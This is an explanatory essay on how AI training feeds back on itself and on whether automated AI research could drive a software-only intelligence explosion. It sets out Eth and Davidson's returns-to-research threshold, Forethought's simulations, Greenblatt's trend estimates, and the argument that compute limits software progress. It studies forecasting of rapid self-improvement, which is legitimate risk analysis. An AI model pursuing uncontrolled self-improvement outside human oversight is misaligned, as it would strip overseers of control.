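# Feedback from post-training and deployment into pre-training, and the synergy argument against a software-only intelligence explosion

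## How models are trained, and what the disagreement is about

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its developer builds it in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Later stages turn it into a product that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks with tools. Developers now also feed material from later stages back into earlier ones. Finished models write training text for their successors, and companies turn records of customers' use into training data.

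Researchers disagree about how far such feedback could go. Some expect it to cause a software-only intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by better software while computing hardware stays fixed. Others think software cannot advance that fast without more hardware and data, or that the broad abilities people care about will not come from inside a data centre.

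### One model from raw text to release

Few developers publish every step. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six open models and their data. The largest has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

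This model's pre-training covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Throughout, the model was given a stretch of text and assigned a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Pre-training took most of the computing power (compute) and supplied most of the model's knowledge. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little practice at doing what a user asks.

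Next came mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase between pre-training and post-training. The training objective stays the same, but the dataset is smaller and of higher quality. Developers usually keep some general text in the mix so that the model retains what it has learned. For Llama 3, Meta gave new datasets a 30% weight and its ordinary pre-training mix 70%, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). The largest K2-Horizon model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth of the pre-training amount, including long documents, worked reasoning, code, instructions and records of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools. Between the first and last of the stage's four parts, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%. Its score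 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%. The model seems to have improved more at working through problems than at recalling facts, though its MMLU score had less room to rise.

Post-training then shapes behaviour and skill. The team made five copies of the mid-trained model and used reinforcement learning (RL) to train each in a different field: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions and abstaining when appropriate. In RL, a model makes attempts at a task and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. The copies trained in RL environments, which are constructed tasks with tools and an automatic score. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, looked for remaining weaknesses, and corrected them with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations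 of good answers. RL and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days.

The last step is deployment. Anyone may download and run the K2-Horizon models. OpenAI and Anthropic instead run their main models on servers they control and sell access, so they accumulate records of use.

### Two return paths

K2-Horizon's pre-training already depended on older, finished models. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pre-training data are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them, at least in part. Two post-trained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote much of this data. Between them, they produced about 1.2 trillion tokens of worked solutions to problems from a pool of some 250 million in mathematics. GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen's solutions as study guides and conversations, which added another 2 trillion tokens.

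The K2 Team also used models as judges. In 8.1 million tutoring dialogues, one copy of GPT-OSS played a student and another played a teacher with the reference answer. The teacher asked questions until it accepted the student's attempt, and the team discarded dialogues where it never did. Smaller classifiers graded 6.75 trillion tokens of ordinary web text by quality so the team could keep the better part. The team also converted fine-tuning conversations from work on the previous model, K2-V2, into plain text for pre-training.

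The team added most of the synthetic material to the training data without checking it. They did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. They reason that a model learns by predicting each token from the text before it, so a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, notation and techniques to learn from. In their view, discarding such solutions would do more harm by reducing variety than good by removing errors.

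Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are other companies' models, however, so K2-Horizon shows that post-trained models can supply data for a large-scale pre-training run, but not that a developer's model can improve its own successor. Summaries of training content, which European law requires, provide evidence that the large companies do reuse their own models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's own models, including GPT-5.4, and describes GPT-5.5 as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic data that came partly from Anthropic models not on the market.

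The same two documents also cover the other return path, from use back into training. Deployment data is whatever a developer can learn from real use, including conversations, ratings, edits, whether users accept or reject work, and how tasks turn out. These records need some conversion before training. For example, a conversation can become text to imitate, a rating can become a label for the better of two answers, and a failed coding session can become a new task for RL. OpenAI reports that it used data from its other products, including ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It says it did not use interactions with GPT-5.5 itself, so this data came from earlier models. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user allows it or sends them in as feedback. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions, so some deployment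 data can exist before the model's public release.

Neither company breaks these sources down by training stage. Anthropic's description of its text corpus puts everything from books and code to reinforcement learning prompts and preference data under one heading. A reader can conclude that both kinds of material are used to train new models, but not that they are used in pre-training.

The effect of a loop depends on whether its data goes into pre-training or post-training. A developer can keep one base model and repeat only the post-training. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training describes how models have taken over much of this work. They write the prompts, produce the answers, label which answer is better and verify results. The coding-tools company Cursor trained Composer 2.5 this way on top of an existing model, Kimi K2.5. A judge looked for common mistakes in the model's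 attempts and inserted a hint where it found one, and the model then learned to behave the same way without the hint. Such rounds can follow each other quickly, but they all build on the same pre-training.

Data added to the next pre-training run changes the base model that post-training starts from. The K2 Team hypothesizes that a base model trained on a wider range of material, including explicit reasoning and planning, is better prepared for post-training. But this makes the cycle longer and more expensive, since a developer repeats pre-training far less often than a two-week round of RL and fine-tuning. Mid-training falls between the two. *ReMiT* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses an RL-trained model as the reference for mid-training a base model, which changes the base model without a new pre-training run. Experiments are needed to determine whether the next model benefits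 from any of these changes.

### Software progress and the uses of compute

Software progress means getting more capability from the same hardware, through better algorithms, data, training methods or tools around the model. A small example is the K2-Horizon family's 36-billion-parameter model, which nearly matches the 32-billion one after training on the same data, even though its network design uses only about a seventh as many parameters for each token.

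For the field as a whole, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to one simple measure based on the training needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

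Better data counts as software, so a model that writes training text for its successor contributes to software progress. It can do this without any contact with the outside world, but collecting records of customers' use requires such contact. Much of the later disagreement is about how much this difference matters.

An AI company uses its hardware mainly to train the models it will release, to run experiments, and to serve finished models to users. Experimental compute lets researchers test ideas before they commit a large training run to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's 2025 estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%.

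In K2-Horizon, the K2 Team compared three mixtures of pre-training data. The mixture that did best in runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked last in the team's forecasts for 32 billion parameters. If the forecasts are right, relying on the small runs alone would have led the team to choose the wrong mixture.

A software-only intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. The company could reallocate them, for instance by serving fewer customers, but automated researchers would also need chips to run on, and those chips could not be used at the same time to test the researchers' ideas.

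### A loop, automation and acceleration

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes a lot of confusion. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, notes that some people use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for improvement without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues define each of these claims separately.

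The weakest claim is that a feedback loop exists, meaning that a system's outputs later become its inputs. This is arguably true of most technologies. The fact that language models are used to write pre-training data is enough to show that it is true of AI.

Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI, working on its own and at equal cost, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Companies might keep employing human researchers for some time after research becomes automatable, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

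Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Automation does not guarantee it, because if every discovery makes the next one harder to find, progress at a fully automated laboratory can still slow down. The British mathematician I. J. Good took a different view in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

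Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Let *a* be the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the amount of new efficiency that researchers add per year: what they already know can make the next step easier or harder. Let *b* be the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and *c* the effect of capability on the amount of new efficiency added per year. With outside inputs constant, growth in efficiency accelerates if

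*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

With invented values of 0.2 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.6. Each time efficiency doubles, the yearly amount of improvement rises by about half, but because efficiency is now twice as high, the growth rate falls by about a quarter. Growth therefore keeps slowing, even though the loop exists and AI is helping. With a total of 1.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 15%.

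The elasticities can also change over time, so acceleration may begin and then stop when some neglected part of the process becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The dispute is over the looser claim of rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration.

Their model allows for two complications. First, AI progress might accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms while broader, economically useful abilities lag behind. Second, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. An acceleration that depended on this spending could be powerful, but it would not be software-only.

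### Three views

On the software-only view, automated researchers inside a data centre could improve algorithms, data and training methods fast enough that progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of hardware. Data from customers and more chips would help, but the acceleration would not depend on them.

The synergy argument is that software, compute and data each make the others more valuable. It comes in several related versions and has no single founding text. If this is right, software would improve more slowly on its own than its past record suggests, because compute and data were growing alongside it in those years.

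The deployment view holds that AI systems acquire most abilities through practice, and that the data for that practice will not exist until the systems are working in the economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) concludes that an isolated laboratory could automate its research and produce models that excel on its own tests but are not broadly capable.

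## The case that software alone is enough

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the chips a company already has may be enough for an intelligence explosion. They are responding to a common doubt that, although AI systems might design better chips, the factories needed to make them would take years to build.

Eth and Davidson's argument begins once AI systems can do every task in AI software research, from choosing a question to testing the answer. By then, an AI company can run a very large number of copies as researchers, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. They estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model of 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expect the number to reach many millions within a few years.

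*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar figure from token counts. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands.

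This assumes that an expert-level system needs no more compute to run than a current model, which may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the compute needed would fall as software improved, so they expect automated researchers to do far more work than human ones soon afterwards.

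These researchers create feedback by improving software. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones, and they find further improvements. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which works against this feedback.

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to compare growth in the research workforce with growth in the difficulty of research. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18. The three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and then a little over one, and if the pattern continued, the infinite series of doublings would be over in 8 months. Research gets harder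 in both cases, but progress slows only if the work needed for a doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time.

### The threshold

Eth and Davidson reduce this contest to one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is the level of software and *R* is cumulative research effort, *S* is proportional to *R* raised to the power *r*.

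To double *S* once, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before it. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers is proportional to *S*, so twice as many are available for each new doubling. Dividing the effort by the workforce gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

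The multiplier is below 1, and progress accelerates, only if *r* is above 1. The table uses Eth and Davidson's illustrative starting point, in which the first doubling after automation takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 |

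With *r* at 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Even a fizzle could therefore bring a very eventful year, at a time when AI systems could already do all AI research. With *r* at 1, software doubles twelve times in a year, about a 4,000-fold improvement. With *r* at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about five months.

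Nobody expects software progress to become infinite. There must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do, so *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above the level of human researchers, since humans are only the first animals on Earth able to do science.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly fuller version, which is common in the economics of innovation:

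*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition as *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1, with *a* equal to 1 − β and *b* × *c* equal to λ.

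The fuller version also separates two questions that are easy to run together. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how sharply. (The table assumes that λ is 1, so that doubling the workforce doubles the pace.)

### Estimates of r

Before AI research is automated, researchers can estimate *r* by counting how many times software has doubled for each doubling of human effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They give most weight to image recognition, where Epoch's median is 1.4 and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of RL and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

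Most of these numbers measure how efficiently a program reaches a fixed level of performance. They leave out post-training, better tools around the model and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these omissions could be worth up to a factor of two, and settle on a rough range of 1 to 4 for *r*. This range is less surprising given Davidson's earlier estimate of about 7 for computing hardware. Eth and Davidson then lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, which spans the threshold, because compute would stop growing.

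Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made newer estimates for image recognition, RL and language models. They used publication records in each field as a stand-in for research effort and compared them with estimates of growth in software efficiency. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1, as low as 0.38 in one case.

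Ho and Whitfill are less confident in these figures than some of the people who cite them. Publication counts are a poor measure of the effort behind a particular advance, because ideas move between fields. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses a kind of connection that draws heavily on work on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of improvement to measure output, so they had to assume steady progress throughout.

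They also tried to avoid publication counts by measuring OpenAI's research inputs directly, using its spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. From these inputs, they estimate an *r* of just under 1. They calculate that fixed compute could cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below the threshold.

The equation itself is a further worry. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times over in a few years. The equation also places no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress, even though some experiments have to finish before others can start. And it counts researchers, when what people mostly have in mind is smarter ones. (A million copies of GPT-2 would discover nothing.)

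This is why Ho and Whitfill want experiments. One would vary data and algorithms separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. They admit that only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests, and that the results might still go into a faulty model. But they think more statistical analysis of existing data would add little.

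### How fast it could go

Chan and colleagues turn the estimates into a forecast. Chan's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier one.

Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation starts from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Growth becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues add up the time for nine doublings and get 17 months. After that, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

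This is cautious in that it includes no jump in speed when millions of automated researchers replace thousands of people, but it is generous about the effect of adding researchers. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. One would expect the speed to less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work, a problem Chan and colleagues themselves list among the obstacles.

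Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's paper, uses much lower values in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It assumes that doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies the speed of progress by only 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. The increase is this small partly because researchers duplicate each other's work and partly because research needs compute. If I replace 1.40 with 0.3 in Chan and colleagues' calculation and keep *r* the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 40 doublings and six years.

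 Forethought still gets a fast explosion, because its simulation starts with a large jump.

The simulation begins when AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and research labour grows in proportion to the level of software. Forethought drew its other assumptions at random from these ranges and ran the model many times.

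| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the time of automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The eightfold jump is modest for a 900-fold increase in research labour. Forethought chose it after looking at several rough guides. These included a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of about ten times, and a simple economic model that gave fifteen times.

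Forethought derived its median for *r* by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. It doubled that figure because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, then raised it to about 4 to account for post-training. It then cut the figure to 1.2 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up, and returns would probably worsen before automation arrived. Within each run, *r* keeps falling as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

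Forethought puts the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years in one at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and compute together. Forethought credits half of that progress to software, so for software alone to produce three years of progress in one, it must advance on average six times as fast as it has recently. The median initial jump in pace is already eightfold, so much of the 60% depends on the guess about that jump, and a typical run could reach three years with hardly any acceleration afterwards. Ten years in one is harder, because it takes an average pace twenty times the recent one.

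Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. The model does not simulate how AI systems would improve software, whether by writing training data or designing algorithms. It also starts from full automation, although earlier, weaker systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries. A version with a gradual build-up gave broadly the same result, as did one that allowed time for training new models.

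Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the process:

- **Diminishing returns.** Discoveries get harder, and extra researchers duplicate work or struggle to divide it up.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers need compute for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could hold software back.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that still need people could set the pace for everything else.
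- **Slow processes.** Some steps take time however many researchers there are, such as training runs of three months or more.

The estimates of *r* are direct evidence only about diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They have a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the problem of tasks that resist automation, but no data on which tasks those will be. They have no direct evidence on slow processes. They conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion, which is a much weaker claim than that one is likely.

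### Greenblatt's argument from trends

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, approached the question through the recent history of language models. He and Mallen call a software-only explosion a "software-only singularity". In an online discussion in early 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that one yielding more than about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress is feasible at roughly 50%.

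He estimated that algorithms for language models had been improving by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Over the same period, hardware had grown about fourfold a year and research labour about 1.6-fold, after adjusting for quality and for the inefficiency of working in parallel. If labour produced most of the improvement, a small increase in labour had a large effect, and an explosion looks likely. If hardware produced most of it, automated researchers with no new chips would achieve much less.

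To weigh compute against labour, Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. He acknowledged an error that a reader found in his first calculation. In the corrected version, algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast as the combined inputs (comparing logarithms of the yearly growth factors). Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives 0.9, just below the 1 required for an explosion. If algorithms improved fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result would be 0.99.

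The calculation treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of research labour. Davidson argued in the same discussion that it is worth about two doublings, because a company can use the saving to train a more capable model. This would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt came to think Davidson's view more likely and moved his probability to about 60%.

So the same trends can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how gains in training efficiency convert into research labour. Forethought's simulation uses the same factor of two, and without it the median *r* would be below 1. The factor is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. There is little evidence for the factor, though few numbers matter as much to the software-only case.

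In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Full automation would start the loop, but this forecast doesn't cover whether progress would then accelerate.

His case also depends on what the extra progress would produce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel summarised this step as the claim that four or five years of progress at the current pace, starting from automated AI research, would lead to a system that could do essentially any job. The calculations of *r* do not test that claim, because they measure software by what it adds to AI research.

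### Why the argument does not need more data

These equations have no term for the quantity of data. Better data counts as software, so automated researchers add to software progress when they select text more carefully, rewrite it or create new practice tasks.

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But models already learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research seems well suited to this kind of learning, because an automated researcher can change a training method, run it and see whether the result is better, all inside the data centre. In biology, feedback from real experiments is slower, noisier and more expensive. The software-only view can still hold as long as AI research itself does not depend on such feedback.

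Models could also learn more from the data they have. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations, and supposes that the first system able to automate AI research will take 10^28 to train. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought thinks it could improve further, because a human expert spends only part of each day studying relevant material, much of it badly explained. Better selected and better written material might bring a further gain of tenfold to a few thousandfold.

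These are guesses about compute, so they are only indirect evidence of how much data a learner needs. Still, people become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on, so it is hard to argue that expertise requires ever more text. It remains unclear whether automated researchers could find methods that learn as efficiently as people do without more chips for experiments.

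### The years behind the estimates

All the estimates of *r* come from years when compute and data were growing quickly. They compare software progress with the number of researchers, so they tend to overstate the researchers' contribution by including progress that the extra hardware made possible. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and train at scales nobody had worked at before, where there were new discoveries to make. Eth and Davidson raise this problem themselves and lower their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 because of it, though the size of that reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement.

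The growth of data causes a similar problem. If software became more efficient partly because companies obtained better text from outside, or paid experts to write demonstrations, the estimates attribute those gains to research effort as well. Automated researchers would then have to replace that supply with data they make themselves. Ho and Whitfill say that evidence that data quality plays a large role could lower their confidence in a software-only explosion, so they put it among the first things to test.

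Published estimates of *r* could also be too low, and Chan and colleagues list several reasons for this. Most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, and automated researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments. But the historical record cannot show what *r* would be with a fixed stock of chips, because the field has not yet gone through a period with one.

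## The synergy argument: software, compute and data advance together

The synergy argument, that software, compute and data make one another more valuable, has two versions. In one, several feedback loops combine. Better models earn money, which pays for chips, and attract users, who supply data. The chips and data then improve the next model. The software loop works, but it may be too weak to accelerate on its own.

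The other version of the argument is that shortages would slow software progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

The two versions have different implications for a company whose hardware stops growing. If the effects of the loops add up, the software loop remains as strong as before and loses only the contribution of the other loops. If software and compute are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can add, the software loop itself weakens as research labour grows faster than the supply of chips.

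### Loops that add up

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In it, only human researchers improve the algorithms, so the only feedback loop is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further improvement, *a*. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth accelerates only when *a* is above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency increases each year's efficiency gain by more than 1%. Economists have estimated values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more research.

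The next version lets AI take part in the research, which adds the core loop from efficiency to capability and back, with strength *b* × *c*. This gives the familiar condition *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1. Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

(*b* × *c*) / (1 − *a*) > 1

The left-hand side is the same quantity as *r*, the returns to research effort in Eth and Davidson's calculation.

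The model has so far held compute and data constant, but its fullest version lets them grow. More capable AI raises economic output, whether that means a whole economy's GDP or one company's revenue, and some of that output pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already at work within companies, although AI companies still get most of their money from investors. How far greater capability leads to more chips therefore depends partly on what investors expect.

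The new resources help in two ways. More training compute and data make the next model more capable even if nobody finds a better algorithm. More compute for experiments, and for running automated researchers, speeds up the search for better algorithms. With both effects included, the condition becomes

(*b* × *c*) / (1 − *a*) + *y* × (*t* + *d*) + *b* × *y* × (*e* + *k*) / (1 − *a*) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity. The values in the table are invented, to show how the sum works.

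| Symbol | A 1% increase in this... | ...has this effect | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Algorithmic efficiency | on yearly improvements, directly | 0.4 |
| *b* | Algorithmic efficiency | on capability | 0.6 |
| *c* | Capability | on yearly improvements | 0.7 |
| *y* | Capability | on economic output | 0.3 |
| *t* | Training compute | on capability | 0.6 |
| *d* | Data | on capability | 0.2 |
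| *e* | Experimental compute | on yearly improvements | 0.3 |
| *k* | Compute for running AI researchers | on yearly improvements | 0.2 |

With these values, the core software loop comes to 0.7, below the threshold of 1. The loop through training compute and data adds 0.24 and the loop through research compute adds 0.15, for a total of 1.09. With the same AI system, growth would therefore slow if the stock of chips were fixed but accelerate if the system's earnings were spent on more chips. However, the total would fall to 0.96, just below the threshold, if a 1% rise in capability raised output by 0.2% instead of 0.3%.

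The middle term doesn't depend on algorithms. If it were above 1 by itself, capability would accelerate because better AI paid for more training, even if no AI system did any research.

The formula assumes that 1% more output adds 1% to each year's new chips and new data. This is reasonable for chips, at least while the company buys too few to push up their price. It is more doubtful for data, because a company can double its revenue without learning twice as much from its users.

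The formula also leaves out how long each loop takes. A company can copy a better training method to all its machines in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, which is one reason they calibrate only the software loop with real data. With a total of 1.09, the acceleration could therefore take many years to become noticeable.

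### Inputs that limit one another

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) sets out the version of the argument based on a shortage of compute. AI research needs both thinking and compute for experiments. Automated researchers can multiply the supply of thinking, but if the two inputs are complements, the fixed supply of compute will limit what they achieve.

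Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

output = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *X*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*L* is research labour and *X* is experimental compute, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows research output, relative to today, when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

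| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

To interpret the first row, suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, one after the other. Even if the thinking becomes instantaneous, the experiments take as long as before, so the project can go at most twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

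Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in the second row, where ρ is −0.2. The ceiling is about 30 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of what the paper calls "superintelligent God-like AIs". At the ceiling, a year's worth of software progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. So even if labour and compute are complements, there could still be a period of dramatic progress. How long progress could go on accelerating depends on how strongly the two inputs complement each other, as Epoch AI points out in a passage that Forethought quotes.

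In the loop model, complementarity lowers *c*, the effect of capability on each year's improvements, as research labour grows. Suppose the core software loop starts at 1.5, above the threshold of 1. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research output. The loop falls to 1 when that figure drops to 0.33%, which happens after research labour has doubled if σ is 0.5, or grown 32-fold if σ is 0.83. Progress continues after that point, but growth in efficiency no longer speeds up.

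The same function illustrates how badly estimates of *r* could mislead if they come from years when compute was growing. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone doubles output, and a tenfold increase in compute alone raises it 1.8-fold. Together they raise it 18-fold. Anyone who saw only the joint increase and credited most of it to labour would badly overestimate what labour could do without more compute. With σ at 2, the error is much smaller, because labour alone raises output 30-fold and the two together raise it 43-fold.

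Software may also need compute for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 leaves capability at 100. Capability then rises only if the company adds compute, reaching 400 when *T* is also 20.

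They also give a reason to doubt such a limit would hold. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that work well at large scale because they expected ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have an incentive to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

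### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The table of outputs above holds compute fixed, but research depends on how many useful experiments that compute can run, and better software could raise that number too. Suppose efficiency doubles, so that the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If each experiment also needs half as much compute, the researchers can run twice as many experiments in total. Labour and experiments then grow in proportion, so neither limits the other even if they are complements.

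In this case, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research, as long as nothing is lost by dividing up the work. The condition *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1 becomes *a* + 1 > 1, so growth accelerates if *a* is positive. This condition is far easier to meet, which favors the software-only view, but it may still not hold, because *a* is negative whenever existing progress makes the next improvement harder to find.

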